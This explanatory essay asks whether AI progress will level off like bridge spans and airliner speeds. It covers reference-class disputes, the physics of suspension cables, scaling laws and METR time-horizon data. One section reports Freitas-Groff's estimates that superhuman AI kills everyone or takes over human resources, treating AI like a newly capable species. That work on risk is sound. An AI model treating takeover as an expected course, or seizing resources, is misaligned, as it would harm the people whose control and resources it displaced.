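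Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about aliens, though they were considering the same history. Hanson thought the obvious guide to meeting aliens was the record of past contacts. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't the trend in those contacts, which he took to have become more peaceful as technology advanced. Agreeing on the class didn't settle the disagreement, because one of them could use its average and the other could extend its trend. The same choice arises with bridges, whose average span and longest span may change differently over time.

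Yudkowsky had a better argument than taw, whose figure of 0 per cent would apply equally to anything else that hasn't happened yet. He did less well against Hanson, whose request for a track record was fair. The class Yudkowsky chose for AI has two members, and neither is much like a computer program.

### How much the choice matters

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) attaches numbers to a whole list of classes, which hardly anyone in the 2010 dispute had done. The numbers are starting estimates of the risk that superhuman AI would kill everyone or take over the resources that people now control. Because they don't measure how fast AI would improve, they can't be used as base rates for the ceiling, pace or feedback claims. They do show how much an estimate can change when a careful person changes the class, or merely changes how to count within it.

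Across all his classes, he put the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Estimates within a single class can vary far more. For the class of newly capable species arriving, one of his measures is the share of available resources that such a species takes over in roughly the first fifty years. His estimates of that share run from 7.72 × 10^−11 to 0.5, so the largest is more than six billion times the smallest.

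Part of the spread comes from the choice of measure. Humans use about half of the world's land. People and their domesticated species make up about 4 per cent of all animal matter by weight, but only 0.016 per cent of all living matter. Each is a fair measure of how much one species has taken, and the first figure is about 3,000 times the last.

The base rate also depends on which species belong to the class, even when the facts about extinctions stay the same. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, the base rate is 50 per cent. But other great apes are clever too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has caused an extinction. Averaging the losses over the eight great ape species lowers the rate to 6.25 per cent, and averaging them over 450 primate species lowers it to 0.11 per cent.

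His class of earlier inventions raises a difficulty that the argument from bridges shares, because the event in question has never happened. To get a number above zero, he used a standard statistical starting point, which gives

estimated rate = (number of occurrences + 0.5) / (number of cases + 1)

The estimate is 6.25 per cent with no occurrences in seven cases and 0.61 per cent with none in 81. Freitas-Groff's estimates for this class run from 0.61 to 6.33 per cent, and he says that deciding which inventions count as threatening is subjective. A rate of runaway technologies calculated from a list with no runaways in it will likewise depend mostly on the length of the list, which someone could extend by counting suspension bridges, arches and cantilevers separately.

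Freitas-Groff does not think these objections ruin the method. He replies to the charge of "reference class tennis" that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the list at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. On his list, the more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI. This is a good defence of making the list, but as he admits, it leaves the weights to judgement.

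### Analogies that pass for statistics

Most people who compare AI to something else have not counted how similar cases turned out. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained about this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). From memories of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people meant by "outside view". Some were forecasting from a reference class, but others were extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a bias by guesswork or finding an idea too weird. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appears both on this list and on his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class.

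Kokotajlo worried that the good record of real reference classes makes people trust other methods called "outside view". He asked people to drop the term and name the method they were using. He considered an analogy to be like a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and looser similarities. The slogan about enormous bridges includes no count of cases, so it is an analogy by that definition.

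Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, is harsher. He accepts that an analogy can help to explain an idea, but he thinks that people keep mistaking analogies for arguments, and that analogies often suggest a specific, credible model of AI where none exists. He mostly criticises people who fear AI, who are quick to find fault when someone compares it to a toaster or Google Maps. His post quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who objects that a person wrote the code that determines what Google Maps does, whereas nobody makes today's AI systems that way. Barnett agrees that Google Maps is a bad comparison, but he asks whether comparing humans facing AI to chimpanzees facing humans is much better, and wants both comparisons judged with the same rigour.

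Cotra's objection to comparing AI with Google Maps applies at least as well to bridges, because an engineer specifies each part of a bridge and can usually calculate what it will bear. But the objection is about how people make something, which doesn't obviously affect how fast it improves. A difference between AI and bridges weakens the argument only if it is relevant to one of the three claims.

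### Three remedies

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice for an insurer, who can narrow the class from drivers to young drivers to young drivers of fast cars and still have thousands of records. It doesn't help with John Smith, because neither of his classes contains the other and nobody has statistics on the people who belong to both.

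Reichenbach's rule gives different results for different claims about AI. For the pace claim, the past progress of AI itself is a narrow class with plenty of data, so a forecaster who follows the rule will use it and leave bridges out. For the feedback claim, the narrow class would be technologies that can do most of the research needed to improve them, and it has no completed cases. Widening the class to include three or four doubtful cases hardly helps, because even a common outcome could easily be absent from so few.

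Better statistics can't settle which class AI belongs to. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that the problem eases when someone makes predictions about many individuals at once, but that purely statistical tools can't solve it for one individual. A hospital that predicts outcomes for thousands of patients can find out where its predictions fail and correct them, but forecasters can't do the same for superhuman AI because they won't get thousands of attempts at predicting its arrival.

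Muehlhauser offers another remedy, which is to weigh several classes together, but there is more than one way to average them. Suppose two classes seem equally relevant, and the event occurred in 50 per cent of the cases in one and 0.01 per cent in the other. The ordinary average is about 25 per cent. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, found by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, which gives about 1 per cent. Freitas-Groff reports both kinds of average for the share of resources that a newly capable species takes. The two figures, 5.99 per cent and 0.0141 per cent, differ by a factor of more than 400.

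People can also skew an average by adding classes. Someone could triple the weight of structural engineering, for example, by entering bridges, tunnels and towers separately. Freitas-Groff guards against this by giving less weight to classes that largely repeat each other. But he then has to judge when two classes are the same in the ways that matter, and averaging was meant to make that judgement unnecessary.

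The third option, supported by Roko's account of hidden features, is to choose a class by shared mechanism. This is the best of the three, but people on both sides tend to overlook that the three claims depend on different mechanisms, so there is no reason to use one class for all of them. The class for the ceiling claim should contain technologies that face the same kind of limit as AI. The class for the pace claim should contain technologies whose improvements come in steps of similar size for similar reasons, and the class for the feedback claim should contain products that do the work of improving themselves. Bridges might belong in the class for pace but not in the other two.

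The remedy requires the forecaster to have a theory of what drives AI progress before choosing the cases, so the cases can no longer serve as an independent check on that theory. Yudkowsky's worry in the 2005 exchange with Hanson, that people pick cases to suit their answer, applies here too. A forecaster can limit this problem by fixing the class before looking at the outcomes and by reporting how the result changes when the class is defined slightly differently. For example, taw's figure of 0 per cent no longer held when Jonii made a small change to the wording.

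The reference class problem weakens the argument from bridges without defeating it. "Engineered artefact" is only one of the classes AI belongs to, and not the narrowest, so the argument is not the default that everyone else must argue against. Neither are arguments from rival classes, including the comparison with a more capable species. The pace claim holds up best because we can test it against AI's own record. Bridges have very little bearing on the feedback claim under any sensible choice of class. To judge their bearing on the ceiling claim, we need to know what stops bridges from growing and whether AI has a counterpart to it.

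## How bridges grew and what limits their length

The longest bridge span in the world barely grew for centuries and then increased in large steps, with long waits between some of them. The present record is only about a quarter of the span a steel cable could in principle reach. These facts contradict the premise of the argument from bridges, that bridges grew gradually until they met their limits.

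### Record spans

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020) covers the longest spans of five types of bridge over their whole known history. It fits straight lines to stretches of past data and measures how many years ahead of the line each new record came. Eight bridges were more than ten years ahead, including four that were more than a hundred years ahead.

| Bridge | Year | Main span (feet) | Years ahead of trend |
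|---|---|---|---|
| Chakzam, Tibet* | 1430 | 449 | 2,230 |
| Menai, Wales | 1826 | 577 | 146 |
| Great Suspension Bridge, Switzerland* | 1834 | 889 | 403 |
| Wheeling, United States | 1849 | 1,010 | 70 |
| Niagara Clifton, US–Canada border* | 1869 | 1,260 | 14 |
| George Washington, New York* | 1931 | 3,501 | 132 |
| Golden Gate, San Francisco | 1937 | 4,200 | 19 |
| Akashi Kaikyo, Japan* | 1998 | 6,532 | 56 |

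The five jumps marked with an asterisk still appeared under the few other straight-line trends that the researchers tried. The estimates of their size are much less reliable than the finding that they happened. Chakzam, a footbridge hung from chains, counts as a 2,230-year jump mostly because spans had grown so slowly before it.

The George Washington Bridge, which crosses the Hudson between New York and New Jersey, has the best claim to be a real leap in modern engineering. Its span was nearly twice that of the previous record holder, Detroit's Ambassador Bridge, which was two years old and spanned 1,850 feet. The increase equalled 132 years of growth at the earlier rate of about 12 feet a year. Percentage growth may be a fairer measure. Fairclough, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretically optimal forms for very long-span bridges under gravity loading*, note that the record has doubled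 roughly every 50 years since 1820. The bridge was about 44 years ahead of that trend, which is still a large jump.

Engineers had most of what they needed to build the George Washington Bridge well before it opened in 1931. They had hung bridges from steel wire since the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883. They also had deflection theory, a method of calculation that accounts for how a heavily loaded cable resists being pulled out of shape. A long, heavy bridge gets much of its stiffness from its own weight, so the designer, Othmar Ammann, could use a far thinner deck than older methods required. Engineers had mainly lacked a client with the money and a reason to cross the Hudson there. So knowledge can build up steadily while the record span grows in jumps, because each new record also requires a site and a budget. This weakens the argument from bridges as it applies to pace, but it also makes the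 jumps in span poor evidence that engineering ability jumps.

Another reason for caution is that AI Impacts studied bridge spans because someone had suggested that they grew discontinuously, so bridges are not a random sample of technologies. Only a wider survey can show how common such jumps are. AI Impacts also took most of its bridge data from Wikipedia without checking it.

The change in the growth rate is more striking than any single jump. The record grew by an average of 0.25 feet a year before 1826 and 35 feet a year afterwards, although AI Impacts found no clear turning point. Someone who extended the old rate from 1820, when the longest span was 449 feet, would have expected the record to gain about 50 feet by now, but it has gained more than 6,000. This counts against using bridges to argue that the past rate of progress is a safe guide to the future.

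Growth in the record span also paused for long periods. Between 1937 and 1964 the record rose by only 60 feet, from the Golden Gate Bridge to the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge in New York, which could have been mistaken for a levelling off. The Akashi Kaikyo Bridge later beat the previous record by 41 per cent.

Turkey's 1915 Çanakkale Bridge has held the record for longest bridge span since 2022, at 2,023 metres (6,637 feet). The longest under construction is the Zhangjinggao Bridge over the Yangtze, at 2,300 metres, though builders of another Yangtze bridge, due in 2031, plan to match it. According to La República's *China busca el récord del puente colgante más largo del mundo* (2026), the Zhangjinggao Bridge was more than half built by August 2026 and should open in 2028. That would keep the record growing at close to its old pace of one doubling every 50 years.

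### Why a long cable struggles to hold itself up

The physical obstacle to longer spans is the square-cube law, which goes back to Galileo. If you double every dimension of a bridge, its volume, and therefore its weight, increases eightfold. The area of the cross-sections that bear the weight increases only fourfold, so every square centimetre of steel has to bear twice the force. If you keep doubling, the bridge eventually collapses under its own weight.

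We can estimate where this happens for a suspension bridge. The main cables hang between two towers and hold up the deck, so the limit is the distance at which a cable can support only its own weight. Latteur and De Wilde (2012) call this distance the limit span in *Limit Spans Of Cable And Arch Structures*.

Take a steel cable with cross-section *A* and weight *w* per unit of volume. It crosses a span *L* and sags by *nL* in the middle, so *n* is the ratio of sag to span. Treat its weight as evenly spread along the span, which makes the total weight *wAL*. Now look at one half of the cable, from the lowest point up to a tower:

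1. The tower holds up the weight of that half, so the vertical pull at the top is *V* = *wAL*/2.
2. At the lowest point the cable is level, and the other half pulls on it horizontally with a force *H*. This pull stops the half from swinging down about the tower top.
3. *H* acts at a depth *nL* below the tower top, and the weight of the half acts, on average, a quarter of the span out from the tower. The turning effects balance when *H* × *nL* = (*wAL*/2) × (*L*/4), so *H* = *wAL*/8*n*.
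4. The tension is greatest at the tower, where the cable has to supply both pulls at once. By Pythagoras it is √(*H*² + *V*²). Dividing by *A* gives the stress, or force per unit of area:

peak stress = (*wL*/8*n*) × √(1 + 16*n*²)

The cross-section *A* cancels out because a thicker cable is stronger but heavier in the same proportion, so thickening it doesn't help it bear its own weight. A longer span requires a stronger or lighter material, a deeper sag, or a different shape.

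If *s* is the highest stress that engineers allow, the limit span is

*L*max = 8*ns* / (*w*√(1 + 16*n*²))

Steel weighs about 77 kilonewtons per cubic metre, and a typical sag is a tenth of the span. Wire that breaks at 1,860 megapascals (MPa) has an allowable stress of 845 MPa with a safety factor of 2.2. These values give a span limit of 8.15 kilometres, four times the present record.

A cable of that length could hold up nothing but itself, and costs become severe long before then. At a span *L*, the cable's own weight uses up a fraction *L*/*L*max of its strength, which leaves the rest for the deck, the traffic and everything else it carries. So

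cable weight / carried load = (*L*/*L*max) / (1 − *L*/*L*max)

| Span (km) | Cable weight ÷ carried load | Total cable weight, relative to a 2 km span | Height of towers above the lowest point of the cable (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 200 |
| 3.3 | 0.68 | 3.5 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 5.9 | 400 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 26 | 600 |
| 8 | 53 | 650 | 800 |

The third column assumes the same load on each metre of deck. Tripling the span from 2 to 6 kilometres multiplies the amount of cable needed by about 26, and going from 6 to 8 kilometres multiplies it by another 25. Most of the carried load is also the weight of the bridge itself. Fairclough and colleagues cite design studies for spans of 1.3 to 3.3 kilometres in which traffic made up only 15 to 23 per cent of the load on the main cables.

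### How firm the limit is

The derivation makes several simplifications, such as treating the cable's weight as evenly spread along the span. A real cable's weight follows its curve, and correcting for this lowers the limit only slightly, to about 8.0 kilometres. The choice of safety factor matters far more. Lewis (2012), in *A Mathematical Model for Assessment of Material Requirements for Cable Supported Bridges*, uses a cable stress of 700 MPa and a slightly heavier steel. Her table puts the limit at 6.8 kilometres for a sag of a tenth of the span and 4.9 kilometres for a sag of a fourteenth. These figures look a little high, because the table appears to leave out a factor that her equation includes, and restoring it gives 6.3 and 4.7 kilometres. Lewis doubted that a 5-kilometre suspension bridge was feasible with the cable then available, since a comfortable sag would need towers 500 metres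 above the deck, compared with a total height of 350 metres for Zhangjinggao's towers.

The formula also leaves out wind, which is discussed below, and it assumes a cable of constant thickness on a conventional bridge. Fairclough and colleagues let the shape vary. They had a computer search more than two billion possible connections between points for the layouts that needed the least steel, counting gravity but not wind. With the steel they assumed, at 500 MPa, a conventional suspension bridge with a sag of a ninth of its span needs almost 290 times as much material at 5 kilometres as at 1 kilometre. (A 5-kilometre span is almost at the limit for that steel and sag, which the formula above puts at 5.1 kilometres.) At 5 kilometres, a bridge with the same sag but with towers that split into inclined legs would need only about an eighth as much material as the conventional one.

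Nobody has built a split-tower bridge anywhere near that long, and it would be hard to do. Still, the calculation shows that the limit on one design may not be the limit on the technology. Materials can also affect the limit. *Ultimate Possibility in Long Span Bridging* (1983) compared the longest bridges of its day with the longest that could support themselves, and found that concrete had almost reached its limit while steel had a long way to go. So the ceiling claim has a sound basis for bridges, because a real limit exists and we can calculate it. But the calculation requires the strength and weight of a material, and the result changes with the design.

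### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November. Its 2,800-foot span was a third shorter than the Golden Gate's, well within the length its cables could support. It failed because its designer had applied a good rule beyond the range where it held.

The rule was that a suspension bridge's own weight stiffens it, so its deck can be shallow. This had worked on the George Washington Bridge, which was extremely heavy. At Tacoma, an earlier design used deep trusses to stiffen the deck. STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* describes how the final design replaced them with girders only 8 feet deep, which saved a great deal of steel. The span was 350 times the depth of the girders and about 72 times the distance between the cables. According to STRUCTURE magazine (2018), the same ratios for the Golden Gate Bridge were 168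 and 47, and Tacoma's centre span was also about 3.5 times lighter. That left the Tacoma bridge without most of the weight that made shallow decks safe.

The deck moved up and down so much during construction that people called the bridge Galloping Gertie. On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, it began to twist violently, then broke up. Many textbooks blame resonance, in which gusts or eddies pushed the bridge in time with its natural rhythm. *Tacoma Bridge Failure* disputes this, because the wind would have shed eddies about once a second, while the bridge swung about once every five seconds. It also points out that the deck had been rippling fairly gently since early morning, then switched almost at once to enormous twisting, though the wind had changed little. A more promising explanation is that as the deck twisted, the wind struck its girders at a new angle and gave it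 more energy, which made it twist further.

The details remain controversial. Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, write that no explanation based on airflow has won general acceptance, and they propose their own model. The faults in the design are much less disputed. The federal government appointed three engineers, including Ammann, to investigate. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, their main findings were that the bridge was far too flexible, that its solid girders acted like an aircraft wing, and that engineers understood little about aerodynamic forces.

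Deflection theory was right about the loads it covered, but it had no term for the forces that a moving deck creates in moving air. On heavier bridges, those forces had been too small to matter. There had been warnings, though, as Arioli and Gazzola list earlier bridges that twisted and collapsed, including the Wheeling bridge, which failed in 1854, five years after it set the span record.

Extending a curve for AI carries the same kind of risk, whether the curve rises or flattens. A rule's past success is good evidence only while the effects it leaves out stay small. After Tacoma, though, engineers began testing bridge models in wind tunnels and went on to build spans more than twice as long.

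### What a longer span is for

A bridge only has to cross the gap in front of it, and there is no benefit in making it longer than that. Often it doesn't need a long span either, because builders can put supports in the water. AI Impacts suggests that extra money can probably add spans more easily than it can lengthen each one. Some bridges are enormous when measured by total length. The Danyang–Kunshan Grand Bridge in China, a railway viaduct completed in 2010, is about 165 kilometres long, but it stands on supports the whole way, so its length doesn't show how long a single span can be.

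Long spans are worth their cost where the water is deep or ships need a wide channel, but even there, other kinds of crossing are possible. The Zhangjinggao bridge will replace a 40-minute ferry crossing with a 10-minute drive. Elsewhere on the Yangtze, engineers are boring a tunnel for a high-speed railway (China Daily, *Yangtze River underwater rail project goes full speed ahead*, 2026). If a tunnel is cheaper or disturbs shipping less, a longer bridge may never be built, even if it is feasible.

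Funding and approval have been harder obstacles than cable weight for the proposed bridge over the Strait of Messina, between Sicily and the Italian mainland. Its span would be 3,300 metres, over 60 per cent longer than the record. On the figures in the table above, its cables would weigh about two thirds as much as the load they carried, which is heavy but clearly feasible. QuiFinanza's *Il Ponte sullo stretto costerà 10 miliardi* reports that the price rose from €3.9 billion in 2006 to €10.5 billion in 2026, though the head of the company responsible attributed almost all of the latest increase to inflation in construction prices. The Italian state auditors rejected the plan in October 2025, objecting to unjustified cost increases, exemptions from environmental rules and incomplete documents, according to Il Post's *Cosa non va nel progetto del ponte sullo Stretto* (2025). l'Adige's *Salvini*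 (2026) reports that by late November 2026 the whole project was to cost €13.5 billion and still needed two approvals.

Physics explains why there is no 10-kilometre steel suspension bridge of the usual kind, but not why only one bridge in use has a span over 2 kilometres. Between 2 kilometres and the physical limit, the main obstacle is cost, and physics matters mainly because it makes each extra kilometre more expensive than the last. Lack of need explains much of the rest, since only a limited number of wide, deep crossings have enough traffic to pay for a bridge and no cheaper way over or under.

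These reasons are specific to bridges. An AI system does not have to hold up its own weight, and there is no obvious point at which more ability stops being useful, whereas extra span is useless once a bridge reaches the other side. Rising cost is the most likely of the three to have a counterpart in AI, where error also falls far more slowly than computing power grows. But the steep rise in the table comes from the weight of steel, so it doesn't show at what point AI would become too expensive.

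## Whether AI progress will level off as other technologies did

Many technologies have levelled off without having to hold up their own weight. They often follow an S-curve, or sigmoid, which climbs slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens as it nears a ceiling. The total number of cases in an epidemic does this, because the disease eventually runs short of people who haven't caught it. In the simplest version, the percentage growth rate at any moment is

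growth rate = *r* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

where *y* is the level reached so far, *L* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At half the ceiling, called the inflection point, the growth rate has halved and the curve starts to bend over.

The early part of an S-curve gives very little information about its ceiling. Something at level 1 grows at 99 per cent of the rate it would have with no ceiling if its ceiling is 100, and at 99.99 per cent of that rate if its ceiling is 10,000. A forecaster would need to know the growth rate to within one per cent to tell these ceilings apart, although one is a hundred times the other.

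### Why aircraft stopped getting faster

The airspeed record is several S-curves joined end to end. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, counts three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each type until it neared its limits, then moved to a better one. The last type, which Alexander identifies as the ramjet, reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Faster flight was physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15, launched in the air from a bomber, flew about twice as fast in 1967.

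Airliner speeds levelled off far below what earlier progress suggested. In the talk *Web Design* (Idle Words, 2014), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagines a Boeing engineer in 1965 looking back over a lifetime of progress. Airliners flew at 170 kilometres an hour in the 1920s, 333 in the 1930s, 480 in the 1940s and nearly 1,000 in the 1950s. The engineer would have expected routine supersonic travel by 2014, but the newest Boeing was slower than the one from the 1950s.

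Cegłowski gives three reasons why planes stopped getting faster. Faster planes needed exotic materials and vast amounts of fuel. They had side effects, such as sonic booms and damage to the ozone layer. And existing planes were good enough, because few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. He predicted that computers and the internet would level off too, and that the internet in 2060 would be recognisably the same as in 2014.

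Cegłowski was not talking about AI, and one of his examples shows how easily the lesson can mislead. When heat stopped chips from getting much faster, manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead. Cegłowski took this as a sign that the years of exponential growth were over. But developers can split the work of training AI across many processors, and the total computing power behind leading systems, which matters more for AI than the speed of each processor, kept growing four- or fivefold a year. In a later talk against the fear of superintelligence, he granted that computers might keep doubling in power for decades before they met a fundamental physical limit.

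"Good enough" is the hardest of his three reasons to apply to AI, because a more capable AI system can do jobs that the last one couldn't, whereas a faster plane does the same job sooner. There is some evidence that demand is still growing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. That figure uses list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own product, so it is weak evidence of what customers would spend.

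### What ten times the computing power buys

Diminishing returns are easier to check, because researchers have measured them. Under a scaling law, an AI system's prediction error is *a* × (computing power)^(−*k*). Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−*k*). The early values of *k* between 0.07 and 0.35 describe how error falls as the amount of training data grows. For computing power, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put *k* at about 0.05 in language models, which gives the following results for a system that starts with an error of 100:

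| Computing power | Error | Error removed by the latest tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 89.1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 70.8 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 63.1 | 7.7 |

The first tenfold increase removes about 11 points of error and the fourth removes about 8, even though the fourth takes a thousand times as much additional computing power. These are steeply diminishing returns, but they differ from those of a suspension bridge. The cost of a steel cable goes to infinity as the span approaches about 8 kilometres, a limit engineers can calculate in advance. Under a power law, a finite amount of computing power is enough to reach any error above zero. Researchers often add a constant to the formula to represent error that no system could remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Even then, improvement doesn't stop at any level of computing power in the formula.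 Progress would end when people refused to pay for the next tenfold increase, and the formula doesn't predict when that would happen.

A small reduction in error can also matter a lot. Suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that fails at 1 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Halving the failure rate to 0.5 per cent raises that to 138 steps, doubling the length of task the system can manage. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites earlier work showing that shrinking gains in accuracy at each step can produce exponential growth in task length. A system's usefulness can therefore grow rapidly while its error curve flattens. A scaling law can't be used this way to forecast task length, though, because prediction error isn't the same as the chance of a mistake at each step.

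### Intelligence as a logarithm

One argument from 2026 goes further, in an attempt to express the ceiling in IQ points. An AI system's chance of passing a given test follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of its effective computing power, which is its computing power multiplied by the gains from better methods. People's chances of answering an IQ question correctly follow a similar curve when plotted against their IQ. Matching the widths of the two curves suggests that a tenfold increase in effective computing power is equivalent to about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100.

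If that is right, exponential growth in resources produces only steady growth in intelligence, and very high levels require enormous resources. Going from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases in effective computing power and about nine in training data. Better processors might supply five of the 18 before heat prevented further gains, and better methods perhaps another five. The remaining eight would require building more machines, but data centres already use about 1 per cent of the world's electricity. Even a computer that used the sun's whole output might not get far past IQ 2,000.

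These numbers are less reliable than they seem. Good data on human IQ stop at around 145, so "IQ 1,000" is a label for 18 tenfold increases and doesn't describe what such a system could do. The S-curves arise partly because test designers leave out questions that every system passes or every system fails. Steady growth in IQ also doesn't imply steady growth in results, because a researcher who is slightly better than everyone else may solve a problem that none of the others could.

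Still, the argument is a useful test of the ceiling claim, because it implies a high ceiling even with diminishing returns. Effective computing power has been growing about tenfold a year. If each tenfold increase adds 50 IQ points, AI would gain 100 points in two years. Even with growth slowing as good training data become scarce, the argument suggests something like IQ 300 to 500 by the early 2030s, at least in subjects such as mathematics.

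### A plateau that didn't arrive on time

The most closely watched measure of AI progress comes from METR, a research non-profit. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks and give the same tasks to AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in much less time.

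| System | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

These figures are rounded from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR (2026) revised its estimates and found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Those rates multiply the horizon by about 4, 7 and 17 a year.

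In February 2026 Ge and his co-authors, from the University of Pennsylvania, argued that the same kind of data could equally well point to a plateau. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest, was 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimates for two models released around June 2025 were 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve implied a ceiling of three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as Ge's paper, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. METR's range for that estimate was very wide, from 5 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above the ceiling.

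Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid by minimising errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The sigmoid had a much smaller error in minutes, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. METR avoided fitting a sigmoid because slight changes in early data can greatly change the level at which the curve flattens.

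The team also offered a model in which the horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason step by step. The first sigmoid's inflection point was in November 2024, and the second's was forecast for June 2026. In this model, reasoning kept progress going when the older source of improvement slowed, as a new kind of engine did for the airspeed record. The forecast stays close to METR's trend until July 2026 and then flattens.

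The trend did not flatten on that schedule. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported fast progress that was becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes some abilities as still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

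Ge and colleagues said that they were not making a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their dates were wrong, but their reason for expecting a plateau still holds. If the gains from each breakthrough level off, the trend depends on a continuing supply of new breakthroughs, which is not guaranteed.

The horizon is also an imperfect measure of ability. In its January 2026 task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. It found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier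 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated ability directly from which tasks each system solved, their scores closely matched the logarithm of METR's horizons, so the same progress looks exponential in hours and roughly steady on a scale of ability. Disagreements about whether AI is "really" improving exponentially are therefore partly about units. The ceiling claim requires evidence that progress is stopping, and steady progress on either scale is evidence against it.

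### Seven more years

Alexander argues that an eventual plateau is no reason to expect one just when somebody happens to analyse the data. He calls Ge's sigmoid the most striking example of this common mistake. Forecasters made the same mistake with solar power, predicting year after year that its growth was about to level off. Alexander lists only failed predictions, so we can't use his list to estimate how often such predictions come true, but it does show that knowing growth will eventually level off isn't enough to predict when.

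For people who claim to know nothing about what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. The calculation works like this:

1. Suppose that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
2. Date the current trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. If it ends within two more years, its whole life will be at most nine years.
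3. In that case, at least 7/9 of its life has already passed. The chance of this is 1 − 7/9, or 22 per cent.

By the same reasoning, the trend has an even chance of lasting at least seven more years. This figure is the median, though Alexander calls it the average. The mean is infinite, because the seven years so far might be a tiny fraction of the trend's total length.

The first step is the weak one. People don't ask whether a trend will last at random moments in its life. They ask when it has become spectacular or expensive, which might be late. The answer also depends on when the trend began:

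| Starting point | Age in years | Chance of ending within two more years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 13% |
| Large-scale language models, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 50% |

Each starting point is defensible, so Lindy's Law has its own reference class problem. It also does badly when people know something about the limits ahead. In 1960, airliners had been getting faster for about 35 years, so the rule would have given a 5 per cent chance that the trend would end within two years. Apart from Concorde and its Soviet rival, it had just ended. An engineer who knew how much energy it takes to push through the air at supersonic speed could have made a better forecast.

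We know something about AI's limits too. If the computing power used to train leading systems kept growing four- or fivefold a year for another seven years, it would increase by a factor of 16,000 to 78,000. Better chips would provide only part of that increase. Someone who knew nothing about a trend in AI except its age might reasonably give a median estimate of seven more years, but it's hard to believe that computing power will keep growing this fast for that long.

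### The best case for a plateau

Limits on money and electricity are the strongest reasons to expect a slowdown. At the current rate, the largest training runs grow a hundredfold in about three years, and power stations can't keep pace for long. A related argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Developers could increase their spending on it very quickly only while it was a small part of the total. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time reported in November 2026 still implied tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. Even if growth does slow to threefold a year, it will be far from levelling off.

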